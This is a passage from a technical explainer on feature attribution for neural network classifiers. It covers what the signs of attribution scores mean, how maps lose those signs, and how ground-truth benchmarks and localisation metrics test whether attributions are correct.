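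For classifiers, people often read a positive score in a third way, as evidence for one class over the others. Whether that reading is right depends on which output the method explains.

### Logits and probabilities

Suppose a two-class network has logits of 1 and 0 without a certain feature, and 2 and 2 with it. The feature adds 1 to the first logit, so a method that explains this logit should give the feature a score of +1. But the feature lowers the probability of the first class from 0.73 to 0.50, so a method that explains this probability should give it a score of −0.23.

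Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call such a feature a weak positive contributor. Their definition for a class y is

1 < exp(ξ_y) < E[exp(ξ_k)]

where ξ_y is the feature's true contribution to the logit of y, and ξ_k is its contribution to the logit of another class k. E is an average over the other classes that gives more weight to the more probable ones. The first inequality means that the feature raises the logit of y. The second means that it raises the competing logits by more, once softmax has applied the exponential function. In the example, the three numbers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Adding the feature multiplies the first class's exponential by 2.72 and the second's by 7.39, so the first class ends up with a smaller share of the total.

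Cai and colleagues prove that a weak positive contributor always has a negative effect on the class's probability. Since the definition uses true contributions, this holds whatever attribution method one uses. It also means that negative scores on the pictured object need not be errors. The long stroke of a handwritten 7 is part of the 7, for instance, but it might suit a 1 even better. (When a test removes high-scoring features and retrains the network, such negatively scored features stay in the picture and distort the result, which the paper calls the Sign issue.)

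With any number of classes, the slope of a class's probability p_c follows from the slopes of the logits z:

∂p_c/∂x = p_c × (∂z_c/∂x − Σₖ pₖ ∂zₖ/∂x)

The sum is the average slope of all logits, weighted by the classes' current probabilities. The probability's gradient with respect to a feature is therefore positive only if the slope of the class's own logit is greater than this average. The gradient of the log-probability is the same but without the positive factor p_c, so it always has the same sign. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) compared log-probabilities with probabilities in Grad-CAM and a variant of it, and with few exceptions found no noticeable difference. This is expected for Grad-CAM, because p_c is the same everywhere in the picture and only makes the whole map brighter or darker.

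A good argument against explaining a single logit is that adding the same input-dependent amount to every logit changes the attribution scores without changing any probability. Suppose the network above also subtracts 1.5 from both logits whenever the feature is present. The feature now contributes −0.5 to the first logit and +0.5 to the second, so its score for the first logit has changed sign. The usual training loss doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the probabilities.

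*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by adding the same term to every logit of an image classifier. The term depended strongly on the units in one corner of the network's last pooling layer. Grad-CAM's heatmaps for the logits became badly distorted, while those for the probabilities stayed the same.

Shrikumar and colleagues prefer logits because probabilities level off near 1, where the formula above gives every feature a slope close to zero. The difference between two logits doesn't level off in this way, and any term the logits share cancels out. The group also suggests subtracting a feature's average contribution across all classes. This removes a shared term too, but it gives every class the same weight, including very improbable ones. Suppose a feature contributes 1, 2 and −3 to three logits that start at 1, 0 and −2. Its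 average contribution is zero, so its score for the first class stays at +1. But the first class's probability falls from 0.71 to 0.50, because the feature adds more to the logit of the second class, the only other class with a substantial probability.

The sign of an attribution score for a difference of logits is easy to define, but people can still misread it. *TRACE* (2026), a study of models that answer yes-or-no questions about sound recordings, computes Shapley values for the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit. A positive score for a stretch of the recording means that it pushed the model towards "yes", whichever answer the model gave. When the event in question occurred and the models correctly answered "yes", the event's net score was +0.420. When they wrongly answered "no", it was still +0.098, so the event had pushed them towards the right answer, but not enough. For questions whose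 correct answer was "no", the net score was +0.019, slightly towards the wrong answer, and only two of the five models had the expected negative score.

The best output to explain seems to vary with the method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses networks that respond to a planted trigger pattern, and checks whether attribution methods find the trigger. Grad-CAM and its relatives tended to do better when they explained probabilities, while methods such as Integrated Gradients did better with logits. This result is only about locating the trigger, and the output that does so most reliably may not give the sign that a user has in mind.

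Some evaluations compute the scores from logits but then measure how the probabilities change. Iselborn and colleagues do this, and describe it as common practice. With several classes, such a test can count a positive score as an error even when it is correct, if the input makes only a weak positive contribution.

### How maps lose their signs

Many attribution maps have lost their signs by the time they are displayed. The simplest cause is taking absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did, which makes a score of −4 look the same as +4.

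Each pixel in a colour image has three scores, but the map usually shows one, so the three must be combined. Suppose a pixel scores +3 for red, −4 for green and +1 for blue. Adding the scores gives 0, so the pixel disappears from the map even though the network responds strongly to it. Taking the largest absolute value gives 4, which hides the fact that the channels' scores differ in sign. Both numbers are valid. For contributions, the sum is the pixel's total effect, while the largest absolute value indicates whether any of its channels matters.

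Grad-CAM and related methods use a ReLU to remove negative values, and where they apply it can affect the result. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Huaiguang Cai, 2025) compares their formulas. In the earlier Grad-CAM example, two feature maps contributed +2 and −3 at one position, and the final ReLU turned their sum into 0. HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and activations position by position, also gives 0 if the gradients are the same at all positions. Grad-CAM Elementwise applies a ReLU to each product before adding, which removes the −3 and gives +2. LayerCAM applies it to the gradients before multiplying and also gives +2. These last two methods therefore highlight the position as evidence for the class, even though its total contribution is negative.

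Huaiguang Cai argues that such methods treat finding objects as if it were explaining decisions. In one of his examples, the picture shows a cat and a boxer dog, and the class to be explained is "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid. The network ranked the orchid as the least likely class, so a good explanation for it should not highlight the animals.

Other methods discard negative values during the backward pass. Deep Taylor Decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, assumes that the input contains no negative evidence and gives only positive scores. Ancona and colleagues found this assumption false for the tasks they studied, because covering negatively scored pixels raised the target output.

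Squaring the gradients before averaging also removes the sign, but it can give a different result from ignoring the sign after averaging. If a pixel's gradient is +1 in half of the noisy copies of an image and −1 in the other half, SmoothGrad averages them to 0. Averaging the squares gives 1, so the pixel counts as important even though its effect on the output changes direction between copies.

Finally, a map can lose its signs when software prepares it for display. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so every value lies between 0 and 1. Scores of −3, 0 and 1 become 0, 0.75 and 1. In greyscale, the strongest negative score turns black, as if the pixel didn't matter, and the score of zero looks fairly bright. *A matter of attitude* (Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda, 2023) criticises this scaling of raw gradients because it makes pixels with zero gradient look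 important. A colour scale with zero fixed at a neutral colour avoids the problem.

| Method | Can it represent negative evidence? | What a minus sign means, or where it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Only as a slope | Raising the feature's value lowers the output |
| Absolute gradient | No | Absolute value |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | No | Squaring |
| Gradient times input, LRP epsilon rule | Yes | The feature lowered the output relative to zero, exactly so only in simple cases |
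| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Yes | The feature lowered the output relative to the chosen baseline |
| DeepSHAP, Expected Gradients | Yes | The feature lowered the output relative to a set of baselines, on average |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | No, for a positive output | Only positive contributions receive relevance |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | Yes | Negative contributions receive relevance of the opposite sign |
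| Deep Taylor Decomposition | No | Assumes that there is no negative evidence |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly | Drops negative signals at each ReLU, so a minus sign can only come from weights before the first one |
| Grad-CAM, HiResCAM | No | Final ReLU, though the sum before it has a sign |
| LayerCAM, Grad-CAM Elementwise | No | ReLU before the sum |

A "yes" in the table means only that the method can return a negative score for a feature that lowered the output. As the workshop example showed, the sign it returns may still differ from the Shapley value's.

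### When can scores be compared?

Within one map, contributions are easier to compare than slopes because they are all in the units of the output. In the weather example with the baseline (0, 0), the wind's contribution of −6 is three times as large as the temperature's −2. Their slopes, −3 for wind and +2 for temperature, have different units, and the temperature slope becomes +1.11 in Fahrenheit. This matters less for pixels, which all use the same scale.

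Even a contribution doesn't generally equal the effect of removing the feature. Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n, which holds if the scores of any n features add up to the change in output when those n features are set to zero. Completeness with a zero baseline is the case where n is the total number of features. They prove that gradient times input, the epsilon rule, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients satisfy the property for every n only if the model behaves linearly. In the workshop, removing all the frames lowers the profit by 4, but Integrated Gradients gives the frames a score of −2. The effect of frames depends on the number of motors, and a single score for frames can't show how.

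Scores for two inputs are comparable only if they were computed for the same output with the same baseline, and the maps were not rescaled separately. Software that divides each map by its largest score gives the brightest pixel a score of 1, whether that pixel contributed 5 or 0.05.

Scores may not be comparable even without rescaling. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, study networks trained on simple logical rules, with some inputs that have no bearing on the answer. In their experiments, many methods gave these irrelevant inputs scores above zero, or scores that varied a lot from case to case. They conclude that a score of zero doesn't always mark an uninformative input, and that equal scores in two cases are only roughly comparable. They also note that nobody has established whether an input with a score of 8 is twice as relevant as one with a score of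 4. (A network can learn to respond to an irrelevant input, so some of these scores may be faithful to the network.)

Raw scores from two methods are comparable only if both methods explain the same output against the same baseline and satisfy completeness. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT can meet these conditions, and their scores then differ only in how they divide the same total. For a gradient and a Grad-CAM map, one can at most compare rankings, which again requires choosing between signed and absolute values. If three features score +3, 0 and −5, a signed ranking puts the third feature last, below the one that scored 0, while a ranking by absolute value puts it first.

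### Should a map discard negative gradients?

Researchers disagree about what to do with negative gradients in images. In *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, Huang and Liu (2024) describe how earlier methods treat them. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients on the grounds that they come from units that the target class switches off. Grad-CAM discards negative values because they probably belong to other classes. SmoothGrad leaves the choice to the user, since the better option depends on the data. Others keep negative gradients because they have found that these cluster around important parts of the image.

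The argument for discarding negative gradients fails for pixels, because a gradient is a slope, and a pixel with a negative slope can still contribute positively to the logit. In a photo of a black cat on a pale sofa, one of the cat's pixels might have a brightness of 20 out of 255 and a gradient of −0.01 for the cat logit. Brightening the pixel would slightly lower the logit, so the dark pixel supports the classification. If the slope stayed the same all the way to white, the pixel would have contributed −0.01 × (20 − 255) = +2.35 relative to a white baseline, and a method that drops negative gradients would miss this evidence for the cat.

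The same reasoning may explain why the best convention depends on the data. Llorente and colleagues write that raw gradients give clearer maps than absolute values for handwritten digits, but worse ones for photographs. The digits are always bright on a black background, so a positive gradient on a stroke usually means that making it brighter would raise the class score. In photographs, an object can be darker or lighter than its surroundings, and the sign of the gradient changes with the contrast.

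The signs of Grad-CAM's scores are better justified, because it works with activations inside the network. These are usually zero or positive, and zero means that a pattern is absent. Huaiguang Cai proves that if one approximates the network by its slope at the actual input, the values that HiResCAM computes before its final ReLU are the Shapley values of the positions in the picture. The same is true of Grad-CAM when it uses the layer just before the network averages each feature map. In both cases, a negative value means that the position lowered the class's logit, as far as the approximation holds. The final ReLU discards negative values, which keeps the heatmap simple but hides evidence against the class.

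Llorente and colleagues propose showing positive and negative attributions in separate maps. The positive map contains the pixels that would raise the predicted class's score if brightened, and the negative map contains those that would raise it if darkened. They also define an active map, which keeps a pixel only if brightening it would raise the predicted class's score more than that of any other class.

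One test of the maps turned the highest-scoring pixels black and measured how often the network kept its original prediction. A smaller area under the resulting curve means the predictions changed after fewer pixels were blackened. For a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) on small photographs, the area was 0.23 for the usual absolute map and 0.11 for both the positive and the active map. For a larger pre-trained network, it was 0.49 for the absolute map, 0.37 for the positive map and 0.39 for the active map. Turning pixels from the negative map white had a similar advantage over the absolute map.

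The test favours signed maps to some extent. The positive map selects pixels where brightening raises the predicted class's score, so blackening them tends to lower it. The absolute map also includes pixels where darkening raises the score, and blackening those tends to help the class. Still, a gradient describes only tiny changes, and blackening a pixel is a large one. That the signs remained useful for such a large change is evidence that they carry information about how the network responds. It isn't evidence that the positive map contains the support for the class, as the black cat shows.

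Huang and Liu, by contrast, use only the gradient's magnitude. Their method adds noise to the image many times, takes the absolute value of each gradient and averages the results. It then reduces the scores of pixels whose gradient varies little between the noisy copies. On three image datasets, it outperformed seven other gradient-based methods, both on their own measure and on established ones. In the backdoor benchmark, too, plain gradient methods consistently needed absolute values to do well. These tests measure whether the highlighted pixels are the important ones, so they support ignoring the sign when looking for those pixels but don't show whether the sign is correct.

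### Signs that depend on the perturbation

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) raises a more fundamental objection to signed gradients. The paper treats the network's output as a sum of waves, some of which rise and fall quickly as a pixel changes and others slowly. Taking a gradient amplifies the fast waves, and averaging over altered copies of the input dampens them, so how much the copies are altered determines which waves dominate the score.

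For Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline, they prove that the sign can depend on how much of the path the average covers, even when the network and input stay the same. Their proof uses a single pixel whose effect follows one wave. For example, let the output be cos(2πx), with the input at x = 0.75 and the baseline at 0. The output is 0 at the input, −1 at x = 0.5, 0 at x = 0.25 and 1 at the baseline. The average slope over the third of the path nearest the input is (0 − (−1)) / 0.25 = +4. Over the nearest two thirds it is 0, and over the whole path it is (0 − 1) / 0.75 = −1.33. SmoothGrad's sign also depended on the range of the average in the workshop example, where the score of the frames turned positive once the noise was large enough.

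Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that a negative gradient doesn't necessarily mean a negative contribution, nor a positive gradient a positive one. That is correct, but the sign isn't arbitrary, because each average gradient is right for the range it covers. Standard Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over the whole path and multiplies by the distance. Here that gives 0.75 × (−1.33) = −1, the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. Completeness guarantees this match when there is only one feature, but it doesn't fix the individual signs when many features interact. A later section covers what one can prove about those signs. The analysis also assumes that the network responds linearly to a spread of altered inputs, which they call a strong assumption.

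They recommend squaring the gradients so that positive and negative values from different parts of the range cannot cancel. They tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by deleting pixels in order of importance and measuring how quickly the network's confidence fell. Lower scores are better. Squaring improved SmoothGrad from 0.179 to 0.157 and standard Integrated Gradients from 0.204 to 0.187. These gains in finding the pixels that matter are modest, and squaring removes all information about direction. It may still suit a developer who is looking for the part of a photograph that a network relies on, but a loan applicant could not use it to learn whether her income helped or hurt.

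## How can anyone know which inputs a network really uses?

To test an attribution map, researchers need to know independently which features drive the network's output, and ideally whether each one raises or lowers it. They call this knowledge ground truth. Photo collections usually come with one label per picture, such as "cat", which is enough to check the network's answer but doesn't show which pixels the answer depends on.

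Researchers have therefore developed substitutes. The loosest is to ask people where the object is. In stricter ones, researchers control the training data, the connections inside the network, the input or the weights.

### Boxes and masks drawn by people

Annotators draw a box around the cat or trace its exact outline to make a mask. A map counts as good if its high scores lie inside the marked region. For text, annotators mark the words they think justify the label. Sarpong and Commey warn that such comparisons confuse plausibility with faithfulness, because a map can match the annotation perfectly even if the network relied on something outside it.

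The method assumes that the network uses the object and nothing else. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, give known counterexamples: image classifiers have failed to recognise a cow on a beach and have mistaken a lush hilly landscape for a herd of sheep. A correct map for such a network would highlight the background, like the snow in the wolf example, but would be scored as wrong because the background is outside the box.

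*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced a popular test based on boxes and masks. In one case the paper lists as a failure, the task was to point at a sink and the map highlighted the faucet. But sinks and faucets usually appear together, so the network may have learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, in which case the map was right.

### Features planted in synthetic data

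If researchers generate the pictures themselves, they can decide which parts carry information. Arras and colleagues rendered 10,000 scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a grey surface, and tested a network that answers questions about them. For a question like "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", only one object matters, and the software that drew the scene can identify exactly which pixels belong to it. The grey surface looks the same in every scene, so it can't help with the answer.

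Even here, the ground truth is clear only for simple questions. One of the more complex questions is about other objects that are the same size as a small brown sphere. The narrowest mask contains only the sphere. A wider one adds three other small objects, and a still wider one adds a large purple cylinder, because an early step in answering the question selects all shiny objects. Arras and colleagues provide all these masks because there is no unique way to define the relevant objects.

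A more recent dataset, from *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), places circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The paper calls it reasonable to assume that the network bases its decision on the shapes. All such datasets need this kind of assumption. High accuracy seems to support it but doesn't prove it, because a network can classify every picture correctly without using everything the designers planted.

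### Perfect accuracy from the edge of the picture

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this in *AttributionLab* with a dataset of two pictures, one for each class. The first picture shows a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The second shows a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. Both the central objects and the edge objects differ between the classes, so the designers counted both as ground truth. After training, the network classified both pictures correctly.

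The researchers then split each picture into two, one containing the central object and the other the edge object. The network still reached 100% accuracy when given only the edge objects, but 50%, the same as guessing, when given only the central ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network relied only on the edge objects.

A benchmark based on this dataset would penalise a map that correctly highlights only the edge object and reward one that highlights a central object the network didn't use.

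With only two training pictures, the experiment shows that this can happen, not how often it does. Nor does the 50% quite prove that the central objects had no effect. Suppose a network calculates

e + 0.2c + 0.5

and answers "round" if the result is positive. Here e describes the edge object and c the central one, with +1 for round, −1 for rectangular and 0 for missing. The full pictures give 1.7 and −0.7, and the edge objects alone give 1.5 and −0.5, so the network is right each time. The central objects alone give 0.7 and 0.3, so it answers "round" to both and is right half the time, even though the central object does affect the result. But in this case too, a mask that treats both objects as equally relevant would be wrong.

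### The Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman described the underlying problem in 2001 as the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Many models of the same kind can be equally accurate while using different information. Suppose two features x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. Then these three models make identical predictions:

- f = x₁
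- f = x₂
- f = 3x₁ − 2x₂

When both features are 1 and the baseline is zero, the correct scores are (1, 0) for the first model, (0, 1) for the second and (3, −2) for the third. The data therefore do not determine which feature the model uses or the sign of its contribution.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose that swapping two features leaves a model's expected error unchanged, and that every model in a class has a counterpart in the class with those two inputs swapped. Then the counterpart is equally accurate and relies on the second feature exactly as much as the original relies on the first. Neural networks meet the second condition because their input units can be swapped. The result does not apply if the features are uncorrelated, or if the training procedure always produces the same model or has a built-in preference for certain features.

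Randomness in training, such as random initial weights, alone can produce different networks from the same data. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured how many near-optimal networks different sources of randomness produced and how closely those networks' attribution maps agreed. A larger set of near-optimal networks did not necessarily mean less agreement, so the size of the set does not reliably show how much the networks differ in the inputs they use.

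This makes any single ground truth for a dataset questionable, because the same ground truth is applied to every network trained on that dataset. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, point out that comparing explanations with one ideal answer hides the differences between equally accurate models, which a developer choosing between them needs to know.

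### Grid cells that cannot affect the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, control the network's connections instead of the training data. They start from an existing test, GridPG, which arranges photographs of different classes in a grid, usually two by two. The network classifies each photograph on its own with at least 99% confidence, so an attribution map for one class should highlight the cell that contains it. Because the position of each cell is known, no one has to draw boxes around the objects.

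But the network processes the whole grid, so other cells can affect the output. If two cells show different breeds of dog, features of the second dog can raise the logit for the first breed. A map that highlights both dogs may be faithful, even though GridPG counts half of it as wrong.

Rao and colleagues' own test, DiFull, rules this out. The network processes each photograph separately and has a separate final classifier for each cell. Pixels in one cell cannot influence the logit of another cell's classifier, so any nonzero score they receive for that logit is certainly an error. The bottom right cell repeats the class of the top left one, which reveals methods that highlight anything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it. A less strict version, DiPart, keeps the separate classifiers but allows some influence across the borders between cells.

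DiFull shows which cells should receive no attribution, but not which pixels matter inside the correct cell. A map that spreads attribution evenly over that cell gets a perfect score, even if the network used only the dog's ears. The test also requires changing the network, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting setup is constructed and not found in typical networks.

### Features generated from the network itself

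Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (*Do Explanations Explain?*, 2022) leave the trained network unchanged and construct the input. They start with an image of random noise and adjust the pixels of one patch until the network gives a high score for a chosen class, A. The patch must contribute to the network's output, because adding it changed that output.

They then create a second patch that has no effect on A, called a null feature. It should raise the score of another class, B, so the optimisation minimises the loss for B plus two penalties:

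[A(both patches) − A(first patch only)]² + [A(second patch only) − A(neither patch)]²

Both penalties are zero if adding the second patch leaves the score of A unchanged, whether or not the first patch is present. An attribution map for A should therefore give the second patch no credit.

The same technique can recreate the saturation problem from the DeepLIFT example, with two patches, either of which is enough for class A. Khakzar and colleagues expect a good method to credit both equally.

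Zhang and colleagues object that the generated inputs are unlike the training data and that it remains unclear which parts of a patch contribute, and how. For example, a null patch might contain two pixels that contribute +2 and −2 to class A. The patch has no net effect, but a correct map gives each pixel a nonzero score. If the software takes absolute values before adding the scores, the test counts 4 points of false attribution.

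### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by choosing every weight themselves. Their main network receives a picture with patches of several colours and names the colour with the most pixels. To recognise a colour, it first needs to recognise whole numbers. The expression

ReLU(ReLU(x − 4) − ReLU(x − 5))

is 0 for whole numbers up to 4 and 1 from 5 upwards. Subtracting the same expression with 5 and 6 in place of 4 and 5 leaves 1 if x is 5 and 0 otherwise. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, identify an exact colour. Later layers count the matching pixels, and each colour's count becomes its logit.

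The ground truth is +1 for every pixel of the winning colour, −1 for every pixel of another target colour and 0 for the background. The −1 is correct only for the probability after softmax, because when red wins, a blue pixel contributes nothing to the logit of red. A method that explains logits would therefore look wrong on blue pixels against this ground truth.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with a collection of small networks, most of which isolate one kind of behaviour. In one network, certain features cancel the effect of others. In another, some features add the same amount to every logit, so they have no effect on the probabilities and should get a score of zero.

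Hand-set networks give the most certain ground truth, but they are the least like the networks people use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't fully resemble trained ones. A method that fails on a hand-set network doesn't work for every network of that type, but one that passes may still fail on a trained network.

Knowing every weight also doesn't settle what counts as a contribution. The earlier workshop function has only a few weights, all known, but Integrated Gradients gives the frames a score of −2 and the Shapley value gives them +1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, note that there is still no consensus on what a correct explanation is. The colour-counting network avoids this problem, at least for signs. Replacing a background pixel with one of the winning colour always raises that colour's probability, whatever the other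 pixels are, so a pixel of the winning colour should get a positive sign under any reasonable definition.

### How to score a map's location

Suppose the ground truth is a set T of relevant pixels, which may be a box, a mask or a grid cell. Several measures describe how well an attribution map matches T.

The pointing game looks only at the highest-scoring pixel. It counts a hit if that pixel lies in T and a miss otherwise:

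accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

The 2016 paper that introduced the game calculated this for each object category and averaged the results. It also accepted points up to 15 pixels outside the object.

The larger T is, the more often a randomly chosen pixel scores a hit. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), the boxes covered 59% of the picture on average, and random points hit them 61% of the time. Photographers also tend to put the object in the middle. In the 2016 paper, always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 69.5% on one collection of photographs, VOC07, but only 27.7% on another, COCO. A method that scores 75% therefore beats this baseline by a wide margin on COCO but only slightly on VOC07.

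Ties can inflate the result further. LIME gives all pixels in a region the same score, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie for the highest score. Quantus, a widely used evaluation library, counts a hit if any of them lies in T. When *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead picked one of the tied pixels at random, LIME and a similar method lost most of their advantage.

The energy-based pointing game, introduced in *Score-CAM* (2019), uses the whole map. It divides the attribution inside the box by the total:

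Σ_{j in T} aⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ

where aⱼ is the score of pixel j. Arras and colleagues' relevance mass accuracy is the same formula with an exact mask instead of a box. Rao and colleagues' localisation score is the same again with a grid cell, counting only positive scores. A map that spreads its attribution evenly scores the share of the picture that T covers, which is 0.25 for one cell of a two-by-two grid.

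Arras and colleagues also define relevance rank accuracy. If T contains K pixels, it takes the K highest-scoring pixels and calculates the fraction that lie in T:

|top K ∩ T| / K

Intersection over union (IoU) turns the map into a set S of selected pixels, such as all those above a threshold, and divides the overlap by the combined area:

IoU = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

Arras and colleagues criticise IoU because it favours maps that cover the whole object, although a network may use only part of it. Suppose an object has 100 pixels, the network uses 20 of them, and a map highlights exactly those 20. Mass accuracy is 1, but IoU is only 0.2. They say that their own two measures, mass accuracy and rank accuracy, avoid this weakness, but rank accuracy shares it to some extent. K is 100 here, so 80 of the top K pixels must come from those the map left at zero. If S contains exactly K pixels and rank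 accuracy is r, IoU is r / (2 − r), so the two measures always rank maps of the same picture in the same order.

Zhang and colleagues adapt precision and recall to continuous scores. If gⱼ is the true value for feature j, then

soft precision = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ|

soft recall = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Soft precision is the share of the attribution that lies on relevant features. It equals mass accuracy if all scores are positive and the ground truth for each feature is 0 or 1. Soft recall is the share of the relevant features that the attribution covers. Recall requires scores on a fixed scale, so the researchers divide positive scores by the largest positive score and negative scores by the absolute value of the most negative score.

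The table gives the chance levels for a large picture where a share s of the pixels is relevant. These levels hold for random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and, for IoU, a set S the same size as T.

| Measure | Chance level | If s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | s | 0.20 |
| Energy-based pointing game, mass accuracy | s | 0.20 |
| Rank accuracy | s | 0.20 |
| IoU | about s / (2 − s) | 0.11 |
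| Soft precision | s | 0.20 |
| Soft recall | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 2s / (1 + 2s) | 0.29 |

Measuring chance levels is safer than relying on these formulas. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested maps against the edited regions of 368 images, and its random map scored 0.172 for mass accuracy and 0.068 in the pointing game. Before the researchers corrected how the images were cropped, those scores were 0.124 and 0.035.

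A map with the same score everywhere is uninformative, but its soft recall is 1 because it covers the whole picture. If a share s of the picture is relevant, the map's F1 is 2s / (1 + s). Zhang and colleagues count an F1 of at least 0.5 as a pass, so this map would pass whenever at least a third of the picture is relevant.

### Scoring with and without signs

All these measures can be calculated from absolute values, which is called unsigned evaluation. Signed evaluation instead compares positive scores with the features that truly contribute positively, and negative scores with those that truly contribute negatively. Take a picture of four pixels:

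| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Attribution score | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The map has found the three relevant pixels and left out the irrelevant one, but two of its three signs are wrong.

- **Unsigned:** The absolute scores and the absolute truth are both (1, 1, 1, 0). Precision and recall are 3/3, so F1 is 1.0.
- **Positive features:** The map gives positive scores to pixels 1 and 3, while the truly positive pixels are 1 and 2. Only pixel 1 is in both groups, so precision and recall are 1/2 and F1 is 0.5.
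- **Negative features:** The map gives a negative score to pixel 2, while the truly negative pixel is 3. Precision and recall are both 0.

A benchmark that takes absolute values cannot detect this error. All eight ways to assign signs to three pixels get an unsigned F1 of 1.0, including the one in which every sign is wrong.

Discarding negative scores doesn't solve the problem if the ground truth has no signs. In the example, this leaves scores of (1, 0, 1, 0). Both positive scores lie inside the mask (1, 1, 1, 0), so mass accuracy is still 1, even though pixel 3 has a positive score and is evidence against the class.

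Most of the ground truths above have no signs to check attributions against. A box shows where the cat is, but not whether its tail counted for or against "cat". Arras and colleagues convert every map to non-negative values before scoring it, which removes the signs. They try ten ways to do this and report the best result for each method and measure, which favours the methods. Even DiFull, where the correct score outside the cell is exactly zero, counts only positive attribution, so a method could give a disconnected cell a large negative score without being penalised.

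Signed scores need their own chance level. A method could find every relevant pixel in a large picture, give them all equally strong scores and choose each sign at random. Its recall for positive features would be about 0.5, and its precision would be the share of relevant pixels that are truly positive. If that share is 30%, its F1 would be about 0.38 for positive features and 0.58 for negative ones. The negative result would pass Zhang and colleagues' threshold of 0.5, even though the signs were random.

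## What do networks with hand-set weights show about location and sign?

The main experiment in AttributionLab tests attribution methods on the colour-counting network from the previous section. Zhang and colleagues presented AttributionLab at a 2023 workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

### A network that counts colours

Each picture is 224 by 224 pixels and shows four patches of different colours on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). The patches are triangles, squares or circles. Each pixel inside a patch has a 50% chance of getting the patch's colour and otherwise stays grey, so about half of every patch is background.

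The network recognises a colour by checking its red, green and blue values separately, using the number detectors described in the previous section. One unit then combines the three results:

C = ReLU(I_R + I_G + I_B − 2)

Each I is 1 if the value matches exactly and 0 if it is any other whole number. For a detector tuned to the orange (255, 127, 0), a pixel of exactly that color gives 3 − 2 = 1. The almost identical (255, 126, 0) gives 2 − 2 = 0, so the detector does not respond to it.

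Real networks often respond unpredictably to inputs unlike their training data. To imitate this, the designers added extra channels that switch on wherever a pixel has neither a target colour nor the background colour. These channels feed into the counter through random connections, so an unfamiliar colour disturbs the count arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues call this the Unseen Data Effect.

The counter adds up each colour's pixels. The main version sends each pixel through several units with different weights, because trained networks rarely use the simpler option of a weight of 1 everywhere. For one pixel the weights might be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and for its neighbour 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Each pixel's weights add up to 1, so every pixel counts equally. A few more layers pass the counts on unchanged as logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities.

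The ground truth values, +1 for the winning colour, −1 for the losing colours and 0 for the background, give only the direction of each pixel's effect. If one colour leads the others by 20 pixels, its probability is within a few billionths of 1, so a single pixel hardly changes it. The researchers also rescale each map's positive and negative scores separately, so the test covers location and sign, but not magnitude. This rescaling can exaggerate small errors. If a map's highest score is 50 and its lowest is −0.01, they become 1 and −1.

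### Which methods find the coloured pixels?

The table lists eight methods in the order of their F1 for positive features, which here are the pixels of the winning colour.

| Rank | Method | Negative scores in this test? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LIME | No | Depends on how software divides the picture into regions |
| 2 | Information bottleneck (IBA) | No | Cannot show negative influence, and blurs the map |
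| 3 | Guided Backpropagation | No | Misses the losing colours |
| 4 | Extremal perturbation | No | Needs the size of the relevant area in advance |
| 5 | DeepSHAP | Yes | Often gives the wrong sign |
| 6 | Occlusion | Yes | Sensitive to the baseline and the size of the covering window |
| 7 | Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Yes | Gives scores to background pixels |
| 8 | Grad-CAM | No | Blurs the map when enlarging it |

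Five of the methods returned no negative scores, so the researchers recorded their precision and recall for negative features as 0. These zeros reflect a limit on what the methods' maps can show. Guided Backpropagation, for example, discards the signals that would show a losing colour's influence.

LIME scores whole regions of the picture. Zhang and colleagues tried two standard programs for finding the regions and got noticeably different results. LIME improved considerably with a third program, the Segment Anything Model, which finds whole objects.

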